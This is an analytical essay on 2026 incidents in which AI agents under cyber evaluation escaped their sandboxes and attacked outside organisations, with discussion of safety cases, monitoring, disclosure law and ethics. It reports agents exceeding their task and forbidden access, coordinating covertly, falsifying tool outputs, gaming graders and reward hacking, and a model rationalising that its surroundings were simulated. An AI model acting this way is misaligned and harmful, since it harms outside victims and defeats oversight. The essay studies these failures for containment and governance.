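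By September Anthropic had largely withdrawn its earlier judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. It described biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task as two failures of alignment. It also found no sign that the models had goals of their own, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did.

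The evidence supports both diagnoses. The open connection explains how the attacks could reach outsiders, and a properly sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but the connection doesn't explain why the models carried on. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, during a test in which AISI had deliberately provided access. OpenAI's case supports both diagnoses too. Its agents knowingly exceeded their task, which is a failure of alignment, but the company had given them impossible tasks and a shared place to leave messages, and it restarted the tests after one breach without understanding how far the agents had cooperated.

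Designers should therefore not rely on a model to stay inside a container that has a way out. Newer models may be more restrained. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a real improvement, but the model's restraint is still a poor layer of containment at that failure rate, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

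### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the agents' research environment, paused some training, shut down the research model and locked away all copies of it. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with network limits both at the sandbox and, separately, in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and building a tool that can halt every run of a given test at once. These changes directly address the shared fault, but Kahn reported that agents at OpenAI got out again in September despite the upgrades.

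Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company has added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a sandbox, blocks the action and ends the run. It also asks outside testers to follow new rules. They must first have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. They must also confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and monitor runs as they happen.

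Another rule is that prompts should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. If the container leaks, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction may lose its effect during a run, however. A reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of restarts when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could be many steps back by the time it matters.

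Testers should also make sure that every task has a solution, since agents with no legitimate way forward look for illegitimate ones. This is difficult for tests like ExploitGym, because testers may not know whether a particular flaw can be used in an attack until a model succeeds, and a benchmark made up only of solved tasks couldn't measure an advance in ability. Letting the agent give up is more practical. Anthropic restarted its research model at the point where its target disappeared and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. The model quit within four turns every time.

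Some repairs have to happen in training. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards for cheating, for instance by breaking into the place where a reference answer was stored and copying it. Such probing became more common during at least one training run. To test how much these rewards matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems far more than it had before the extra training. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and had flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

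## How a safety case for a contained experiment works

OpenAI and Anthropic both had reasons to think their containers would hold. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, and Anthropic's staff believed their test environments had no connection at all. A safety case sets out such reasons before an experiment starts, so that other people can look for weak ones. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the method was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car engineers also use it.

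### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "agents in this sandbox cannot reach the public internet". The evidence might be that a test connection from the sandbox failed. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, including why one failed connection suggests that every other route an agent might try is also blocked. A defeater is a fact or possibility that would make this argument fail. For example, the agents might be able to reach another service that can itself reach the internet, as was true of OpenAI's package service. Whoever writes the case must then answer the defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the defeater open and estimate how much it matters.

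The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a template that AISI published in November 2024 for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The template bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for breaking down a large safety claim. Developers first describe exactly what they will run and where. They replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the server. They justify their assumptions about the setting and divide the system into parts. Then they show that each part is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes alone, and finally that the parts are unlikely to cause them together.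 The last step would have mattered in July, because a case that considered the ExploitGym agents one at a time would have missed the main danger, which was that they pooled their findings.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, developers claim that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support the claim, a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, lists ways of causing the harm and designs tasks that those methods would require. The model must fail these tasks even after extra training on them. Developers can rarely use this argument when an experiment tests attack skill, because they run the test to find out whether the model has that skill, and for current models they often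 know that it does.

A control argument holds that restrictions around the system would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. This is hard to show because tests differ from real use, and because some inputs are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up later. Clymer and colleagues thought that overcoming these difficulties for advanced systems would probably take fundamental advances in research.

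A deference argument relies on AI advisers that can judge whether another system is safe at least as well as human experts can. People already defer to AI in a modest way. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July incident, they had six days to examine more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the attack. A deference argument therefore depends on a good trustworthiness argument about the adviser.

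Containment is a form of control. The safety case must show that a particular system cannot cause serious harm from a particular environment, so changing either one can invalidate it. Singh and colleagues similarly define a sandbox by the system under test, the model of its surroundings and the boundary, and tie every result to that combination. Further training changes the system, while a new tool, a longer time limit or a software update changes the environment. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, any safety case for the old service no longer applied, and agents got through the new one in less than two days.

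Clymer and colleagues make each safety case valid for a fixed period and want auditors to withdraw approval as soon as new evidence undermines the case. For a training run, the case would have to expire very often or cover every version of the model up to some stated level of ability.

### A case for a cyber evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a test like ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. The top claim of its safety case might read: "For the next four weeks, agents using this version of the model in this installation, for at most 24 hours per run, will not gain unauthorised access to an outsider's computer or copy the model's weights out of the laboratory." The claim covers all the agents together.

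The claim must include a definition of harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines a case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted as severe harm by that standard. A laboratory that wants to know whether its container works needs a much lower threshold.

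Five sub-claims support the top claim. If the sub-claims about the boundary and the configuration are true, no breach occurs. If a breach does occur, monitoring and shutdown should keep it short, and damage limits should keep its effects small.

| Sub-claim | Evidence to collect | Strongest defeater | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: agents cannot get out by any route, including through shared services | Attacks on the container by experts and by the strongest available models; two separate network controls | An unknown flaw in a service that connects to both sides | False at OpenAI |
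| Configuration: the installation in use matches the one in the case | Connection tests before each batch and after each change, by someone who did not set it up | Two teams each misunderstand what the other has set up | False at Anthropic |
| Monitoring: staff recognise a breach within minutes | Staged breaches, with the time to recognition; records that agents cannot alter | Staff see the warning but misjudge it | False at both |
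| Shutdown: staff order a stop promptly, and everything stops | Timed drills; a list of all the work that agents have started | Nobody gives the order, or some work continues after it | False at OpenAI |
| Damage limits: an agent that gets out can do little | An inventory of the passwords, data and systems within reach | Agents find other people's passwords outside | False for outsiders; true for both companies' customer data |

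The top claim can survive a false sub-claim, because serious harm requires both a breach and a failure to limit it:

*P(serious harm) = P(breach) × P(the harm becomes serious, given a breach)*

Estimates of the second factor can easily be too optimistic. An agent that has got past the boundary is likely to be more skilled or more persistent than the average agent, so it may also be better at evading the monitors. A drill in which an ordinary agent triggers the alarm doesn't show that the monitors would catch this one.

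The configuration sub-claim is the easiest to check. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes an independent verifier that tries a forbidden connection, then checks a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the control blocked it. The verifier doesn't need to understand the agent's plan or be as capable as the agent, because checking that a connection fails is much easier than solving a hacking task. Such a check would very probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. It would have been less useful against the flaws in OpenAI's package service, since a verifier tests only the routes someone has thought of.

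Monitoring failed at OpenAI even though a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI reports that on 27 June the tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the package service, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the June alert gave staff two weeks' warning. The sub-claim therefore has to cover what people decide when they see an alert, and the drills that support it have to include those people.

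The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the monitors were reading different records. A cautious author would count a transcript as evidence only if it is confirmed by a separate record that the agents could not access.

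A stop order may also leave something running because, as Lu points out, an agent may have delegated work, scheduled a task for later, or started a program that acts when the agent stops responding. Shutdown therefore requires a protected list of everything the agents have started. OpenAI had a similar problem with the models themselves. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

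The limits on damage held where the companies controlled what the agents could reach. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to customer data or to its own sensitive systems. Outsiders had less protection, because agents used passwords that other people had left exposed on the internet. An inventory of the laboratory's own secrets would not have included those passwords. Since the damage after a breach depends largely on how well outsiders have secured their systems, the safety case has to rest mainly on preventing the breach.

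Lu's remedy is to put the sandbox inside a second boundary with its own controls. Between the two boundaries are the monitors and a simulated outside system for escaping agents to find. If an agent crosses the inner boundary, the run may continue while staff watch. The run must stop if the outer boundary is threatened, if the run reaches a preset limit, or if the monitors can no longer track the agent. The laboratory then gets evidence from near misses, which are more common than real escapes.

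### What a clean record is worth

Laboratories run many thousands of tests, so it is tempting to rely on the record. Suppose 3,000 runs end without a breach, and each had the same independent probability *p* of one. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

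The clean record therefore cannot rule out a true breach rate as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 100 breaches in 100,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is three divided by the number of runs.

Stricter targets soon become impossible to test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a target of one in 10,000. If a laboratory adopted that as its breach rate per run, it would need about 30,000 clean runs to support the claimed rate. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If that period included 100,000 runs and every breach were a catastrophe, the probability per run would have to be about one in 100 million, and the laboratory would need about 300 million clean runs. Most breaches would be far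 less serious, but more runs would not show this, so the laboratory would need a separate argument about damage.

A run is also an awkward unit for measuring risk because, as Lu notes, an agent can plan, fail and try another route many times within a single run. If the 3,000 clean runs lasted two hours each, they add up to 6,000 hours, which puts the upper bound at one breach per 2,000 hours. A 30-hour run could then have up to a 1.5 per cent chance of a breach. This estimate assumes that an agent is no more dangerous in its thirtieth hour than in its first, but OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

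Anthropic found six breaching runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound would be about 8 in 100,000, but they weren't, because all six breaches depended on the same misconfiguration and four hit the same organisation. Agents had little chance of getting out of properly sealed environments and a much higher chance when they had an open connection, so the average rate describes neither group well. The count also includes only the breaches that the search found, and Anthropic later discovered an incident that its first search had missed.

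A simple example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs came in ten batches of 300, each with its own network configuration, and that a faulty configuration always leads to a breach somewhere in its batch. The laboratory has then tested ten configurations, not 3,000 independent runs. The upper bound on the share of faulty configurations is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26,

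so as many as a quarter of them could be faulty. OpenAI's runs in July were dependent in another way, since each agent that found something useful could tell the others.

An old model's record doesn't bound the rate for a stronger one either. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American in July 2026 that tests like OpenAI's had been "totally normal" for years, and that what had changed was the capability of the models. Years of clean runs may have shown only that the earlier models weren't capable of getting out. A laboratory learns more by having the strongest available model attack the container on purpose, with advantages that the new model won't have, such as a plan of the network and extra time. This test can still miss weaknesses that a much better model would find, but it gives the laboratory some evidence about the boundary itself.

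### Whether a model's restraint counts as a layer

Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so an agent that finds a way out of containment might decide not to use it. Should that count toward the safety case?

There is a reasonable argument for counting the model's trained restraint in the safety case. A software flaw that opens the network doesn't by itself change the model's values, so restraint may still work when a network control fails. The effect can also be large, as OpenAI found when it restored its product's instructions and surrounding software. Even weak restraint does some good. If Claude Mythos 5.1's failure rate in Anthropic's simulations carried over to real openings, 100 openings would lead to about 30 attacks.

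Testing often removes a model's restraint, so a safety case for a test of a "helpful-only" model cannot count refusals as a layer of protection. Some restraint can remain, though. Anthropic's models kept their safety training during the incidents, and a laboratory could in principle train a model to attack its assigned target as hard as it can and leave everything else alone. But the laboratory would need to test that exact version, because removing refusals might also make the model less likely to stay within limits.

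Circular reasoning is harder to avoid. If the experiment tests whether a model can be trusted, its safety case can't assume that the model is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues instead assume in their control arguments that some of the models will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe.

Restraint can also fail in all the agents at once, because copies of a model share the same training. Nearly all the agents established on OpenAI's message board joined an attack that agents had recognised as unethical. Multiplying the failure rates of individual agents would have greatly underestimated the chance of this happening. Finally, a test environment can weaken restraint, because a model may not hold back if it persuades itself, as Mythos 5 did, that everything around it is simulated.

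These objections seem strong enough that the argument for the top claim shouldn't rely on the model's restraint. The case should still work if the reader crosses out every sentence about the model's good intentions. A laboratory may use measured restraint to estimate how many minor incidents to expect, and it should keep any restraint that doesn't spoil the test, but it shouldn't accept a weaker boundary because of it.

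### How much confidence such cases deserve

The British government has done much to bring safety cases to AI. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute announced a programme of "sketches", detailed drafts of parts of a case that include guesses where evidence is missing. It wanted to combine experiments, mathematical arguments, evidence about the organisation running the system, and evidence that a well-motivated red team had failed to break the protections. It also said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reached a similar conclusion two months later. In February 2025 *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presented papers on using safety cases to put developers' published safety plans into practice.

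Research since then has been fairly critical. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI work uses the name "safety case" without the substance. Engineers consider an aircraft safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to argue at the end of development that their tests found nothing wrong. The result can be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. For a container, the equivalent would be a safety case written after the sandbox is finished and the model is ready to run.

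DeepMind's safety case argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. In an outside review, Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in use. They also doubted that harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The update went out by a trusted route and the ordinary checks failed, and a package service could cause harm in the same way. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or meant it as research, but they praised the company for publishing it.

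Neither that case nor the worked case with the one-in-10,000 target includes a confidence assessment. The worked case lists this omission among its open defeaters, along with the fact that nobody had derived the target from anything. The number is therefore an aspiration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a wider lack of stable scientific consensus, so there isn't yet an agreed method for producing a better number.

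Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the July incident, has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", meaning their influence on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout a project. Both could be right, since someone who has to justify going ahead tends to look for reasons to do so. Clymer and colleagues suggest that an outside team should write an opposing "risk case". According to Feakins and colleagues, British defence authorities have rejected risk cases, but these were originally meant to replace safety cases, which is a more drastic change than reading the two together. Barrett and colleagues found it useful to write three such "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument.

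For a contained experiment, the list of sub-claims and defeaters is probably more useful than any overall probability. An author who had to name the strongest defeater for OpenAI's boundary might well have named the package service, particularly after agents had misused it in May. The list could have given staff a reason to remove the service before July, though it would not have revealed the particular flaw.

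Outside review is slow. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case, whereas OpenAI restarted its attack tests the day after rebuilding the package service. Lu suggests that laboratories could save time by sharing test infrastructure and reusing the evidence about its controls, as long as each checks what is different in its own set-up. AISI released parts of its own evaluation software in June 2026. But shared infrastructure can also spread mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both used Irregular's test environments, and both found open connections that were supposed to be closed.

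## What transparency does and does not do

About six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The argument for the safe container depends on transparency revealing failures, while they are still small, to someone who can stop the experiment. Here the team saw the failure early, but the experiments continued. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled its response in early July did not know about the message board or what the agents' cooperation meant.

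It is therefore more useful to ask who sees what in an experiment, when they see it, and what power they have to act on it than to ask whether the experiment is transparent.

| Who | What they saw | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | Late May, about six weeks before the breach | Pass it on, but it did not reach the leaders of the July response |
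| OpenAI's on-call staff | Suspicious traffic, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | 27 June, two weeks before the breach | Call for a stop, but they advised that none was needed |
| Hugging Face | An intruder of unknown origin | Announced on 16 July | Shut the intruder out, but not halt the agents at their source |
| Two organisations that Anthropic's models had entered | Nothing | Anthropic told them in late July | Nothing until then |
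| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board | From 29 July, after the harm | Publish, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

On 27 June, the staff on call found the message board but misjudged it, so more monitoring would not have helped. A week later, their colleagues rebuilt the package service without understanding what the agents had used it for. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. The rules will also specify which teams must respond, who can pause an experiment and who can approve restarting it. Engineers are working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged about it don't answer. These measures give staff a way to act on a warning, but someone still has to recognise it.

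### What the experimenters see

OpenAI already had monitoring programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These programs covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, leaving plenty of time to stop the tests.

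The estimate may overstate how well the monitors work. By August OpenAI's staff knew what the incident looked like, and they used that knowledge to make the monitors in their retrospective review better at catching the same behaviour. The result is therefore little evidence of how the monitors would handle a different kind of escape. The claim is believable for this incident because the agents reasoned very openly about trying to deceive the automated graders.

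Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents, with a worse result. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most. The model had argued itself into believing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic found that this argument misled the monitor too. The same monitor caught the other incidents, and a separate set of monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A model's reasoning can include excuses as well as plans, so a monitor that reads it also needs evidence from outside the model.

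A model's answers can also depend on who it is told will see them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The volume of transcripts also limits how much people can review themselves. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude review them. Although the experimenters can in principle see everything, they mostly see what another model selects for them.

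### What the system is told

Anthropic thinks its models might have behaved differently if their prompts had told them they had internet access, instead of falsely telling them they had none.

OpenAI's agents also held a false belief. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a scoring check that they thought was in place, but OpenAI had left it out.

If OpenAI had told the agents that its scoring counted only the flag, an agent could have submitted a forged flag and stopped. This would have been safer for outsiders but would have made the measurement worthless.

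A better approach is to separate the information an agent needs to stay within its limits from the information that would mainly help it escape. The agent needs to know which systems it may access, that some tasks may have no solution, and how to stop or ask for help. It does not need a map of the network or the locations of the tripwires to stay within its limits, and a laboratory can keep those secret without saying anything false.

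Whether to tell an agent that someone is monitoring it is a harder case. Telling it might deter misbehaviour, but would also make the test less like ordinary use, so an experimenter who wants to see natural behaviour has a decent reason not to mention monitoring. This doesn't justify denying it, because a model that often finds its instructions wrong about its surroundings may start to discount accurate ones too.

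### Notice to people who may be harmed

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified three incidents by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation went at least 88 days without knowing that a model had been inside its systems. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, went unnoticed for at least six months. These delays matter because an organisation that doesn't know about a theft has no particular reason to change its passwords.

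The events of 20 July show how much one company can achieve by notifying another. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the two investigations within a day of OpenAI's first alert. They had not made the connection three days earlier, when OpenAI asked only about its own data.

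A laboratory usually can't warn potential victims before an experiment because it can't know whom an escaped agent would attack. It could give large hosting companies a contact who answers at any hour and a way to recognise traffic from its test environments. Real attackers might try to imitate that traffic, so a hosting company should still block it before asking the laboratory about it.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

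Under an agreement reached on 29 July, OpenAI also hosted two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 by their own estimate.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done anything worse. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its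 planned repairs. The warnings in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July fell outside the period.

The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and general terms of the work. It withheld some details of how the model was trained and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning.

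Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They were on site while OpenAI was still investigating, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and got a response when they complained about gaps. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Wijk's team revised its report substantially as the evidence improved. Perhaps the best argument for the exercise is that it corrected OpenAI's first public account of why the agents attacked.

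Critics thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Three people had six days, which works out to about 72 transcripts per person per day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. A more basic objection is that OpenAI chose the dates and the questions and then got credit for an independent investigation, while METR and Redwood depend on its goodwill to be invited again. Some critics want a neutral body with the powers of an air-crash investigator, backed by law if companies refuse to cooperate.

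The investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The report seems to be good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it contains almost no evidence of why OpenAI missed the warnings, because the investigators could not ask about this under the agreement.

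METR had already called for more thorough investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wants companies to log incidents routinely and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In a root-cause investigation, researchers would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned repairs would work. They would need to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

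Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own four incidents comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information.

A company's right to redact can affect an outside review very little or a great deal, so readers should ask what the reviewers saw as well as what the company removed. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. Those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

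### Legal duties to disclose

A week after OpenAI's announcement, former board member Helen Toner wrote in Fortune (2026) that the world knew about the incident only because two companies had chosen to disclose it. She argued that no current policy on the risks of frontier models would have required them to alert the public or even a government.

California's law comes close to confirming this. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. The break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near meeting most of the definition, which requires that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised, meaning more than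 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, but the company found little sign that they meant to fool human reviewers, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a firm can comply fully without the public learning anything.

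The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and credentials may or may not count as serious harm to property. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release appears to be exempt, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

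Toner's claim may be a little too broad for Europe, because the code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a five-day deadline for an initial report when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

None of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. Data-breach law mostly puts the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, which doesn't help when the holder hasn't noticed the breach. The reporting deadlines in these rules also run from when the developer finds out, so a developer that doesn't check its transcripts may never have anything to report.

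### What openness costs

Publishing a full account of an escape can help future attackers. The usual remedy is to disclose the flaw in stages, first to those who can fix it. OpenAI told the maker of its package service about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its technical report. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

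Security is a weaker excuse for some omissions than for others. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and asked about it but got no answer. Hugging Face's account, by contrast, included lines of code. A prompt would probably help an attacker much less than working attack code, and outsiders need the prompt to judge how clearly the agents disobeyed.

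Openness can also help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern for anyone who believes that faster development is dangerous. METR's partial solution was to keep the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which lets the public know that the evidence exists but not check it.

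Disclosing safety failures is useful largely because it helps rivals. Anthropic searched its own transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

The hardest problem to deal with is that transparency gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. In August, the same week that OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigating a break-in is their job, and the victims have a right to answers. But an executive at another company could reasonably conclude that a thorough search of old transcripts would mainly produce evidence for lawyers.

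A company that doesn't look for incidents may still be caught, because the victim may find out first. Hugging Face detected its intruder and had called in the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But victims often don't find out, which leaves companies with an incentive not to look. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, the organisations its models entered might still not know. Regulators could reduce this incentive by going easier on firms that report themselves, or by requiring routine logging and searches so that a company can't avoid the duty to report by failing to look. The logging that METR proposes would do some of this, but only if someone outside the company can check that it happens.

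## Ethical conditions for running the experiment

Logs and disclosure deal with experiments that have already run, but the argument for the safe container also depends on ethical limits to keep the worst experiments from starting. These limits apply to the experimenters and are separate from any values that developers train into a model. In July some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face because they judged it unethical. OpenAI also reported that one agent, which wanted to email a stranger for access to a dataset, first asked the other agents for "CONSENT or VETO" and was told not to send the email. A safety case shouldn't depend on such restraint in the system under test. The experimenters were responsible for giving outsiders a say, but they hadn't consulted any.

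### New technology as an experiment on society

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is only partly experimental, because after more than fifty years of using it, engineers know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

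Regulators usually try to predict a technology's effects before people adopt it. Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks prediction is limited by a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, society may depend on it so heavily that it is very hard to change. Prediction can also distract people from more ordinary problems by drawing attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet.

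The alternative is to introduce the technology in small steps, watch what happens and correct mistakes, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal social engineering. Even careful planning can't prevent every surprise, so introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. Van de Poel wants people to run this experiment deliberately and under ethical conditions.

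Testing a model in a sandbox introduces nothing into society while the container holds. Laboratory tests like this are among the reasonable ways of learning about risks that van de Poel's first condition requires experimenters to try before they involve the public. But a leak turns the test into an experiment on society that nobody has prepared for, so an experimenter who can't rule out a leak should consider the other conditions too.

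### Why individual consent fails

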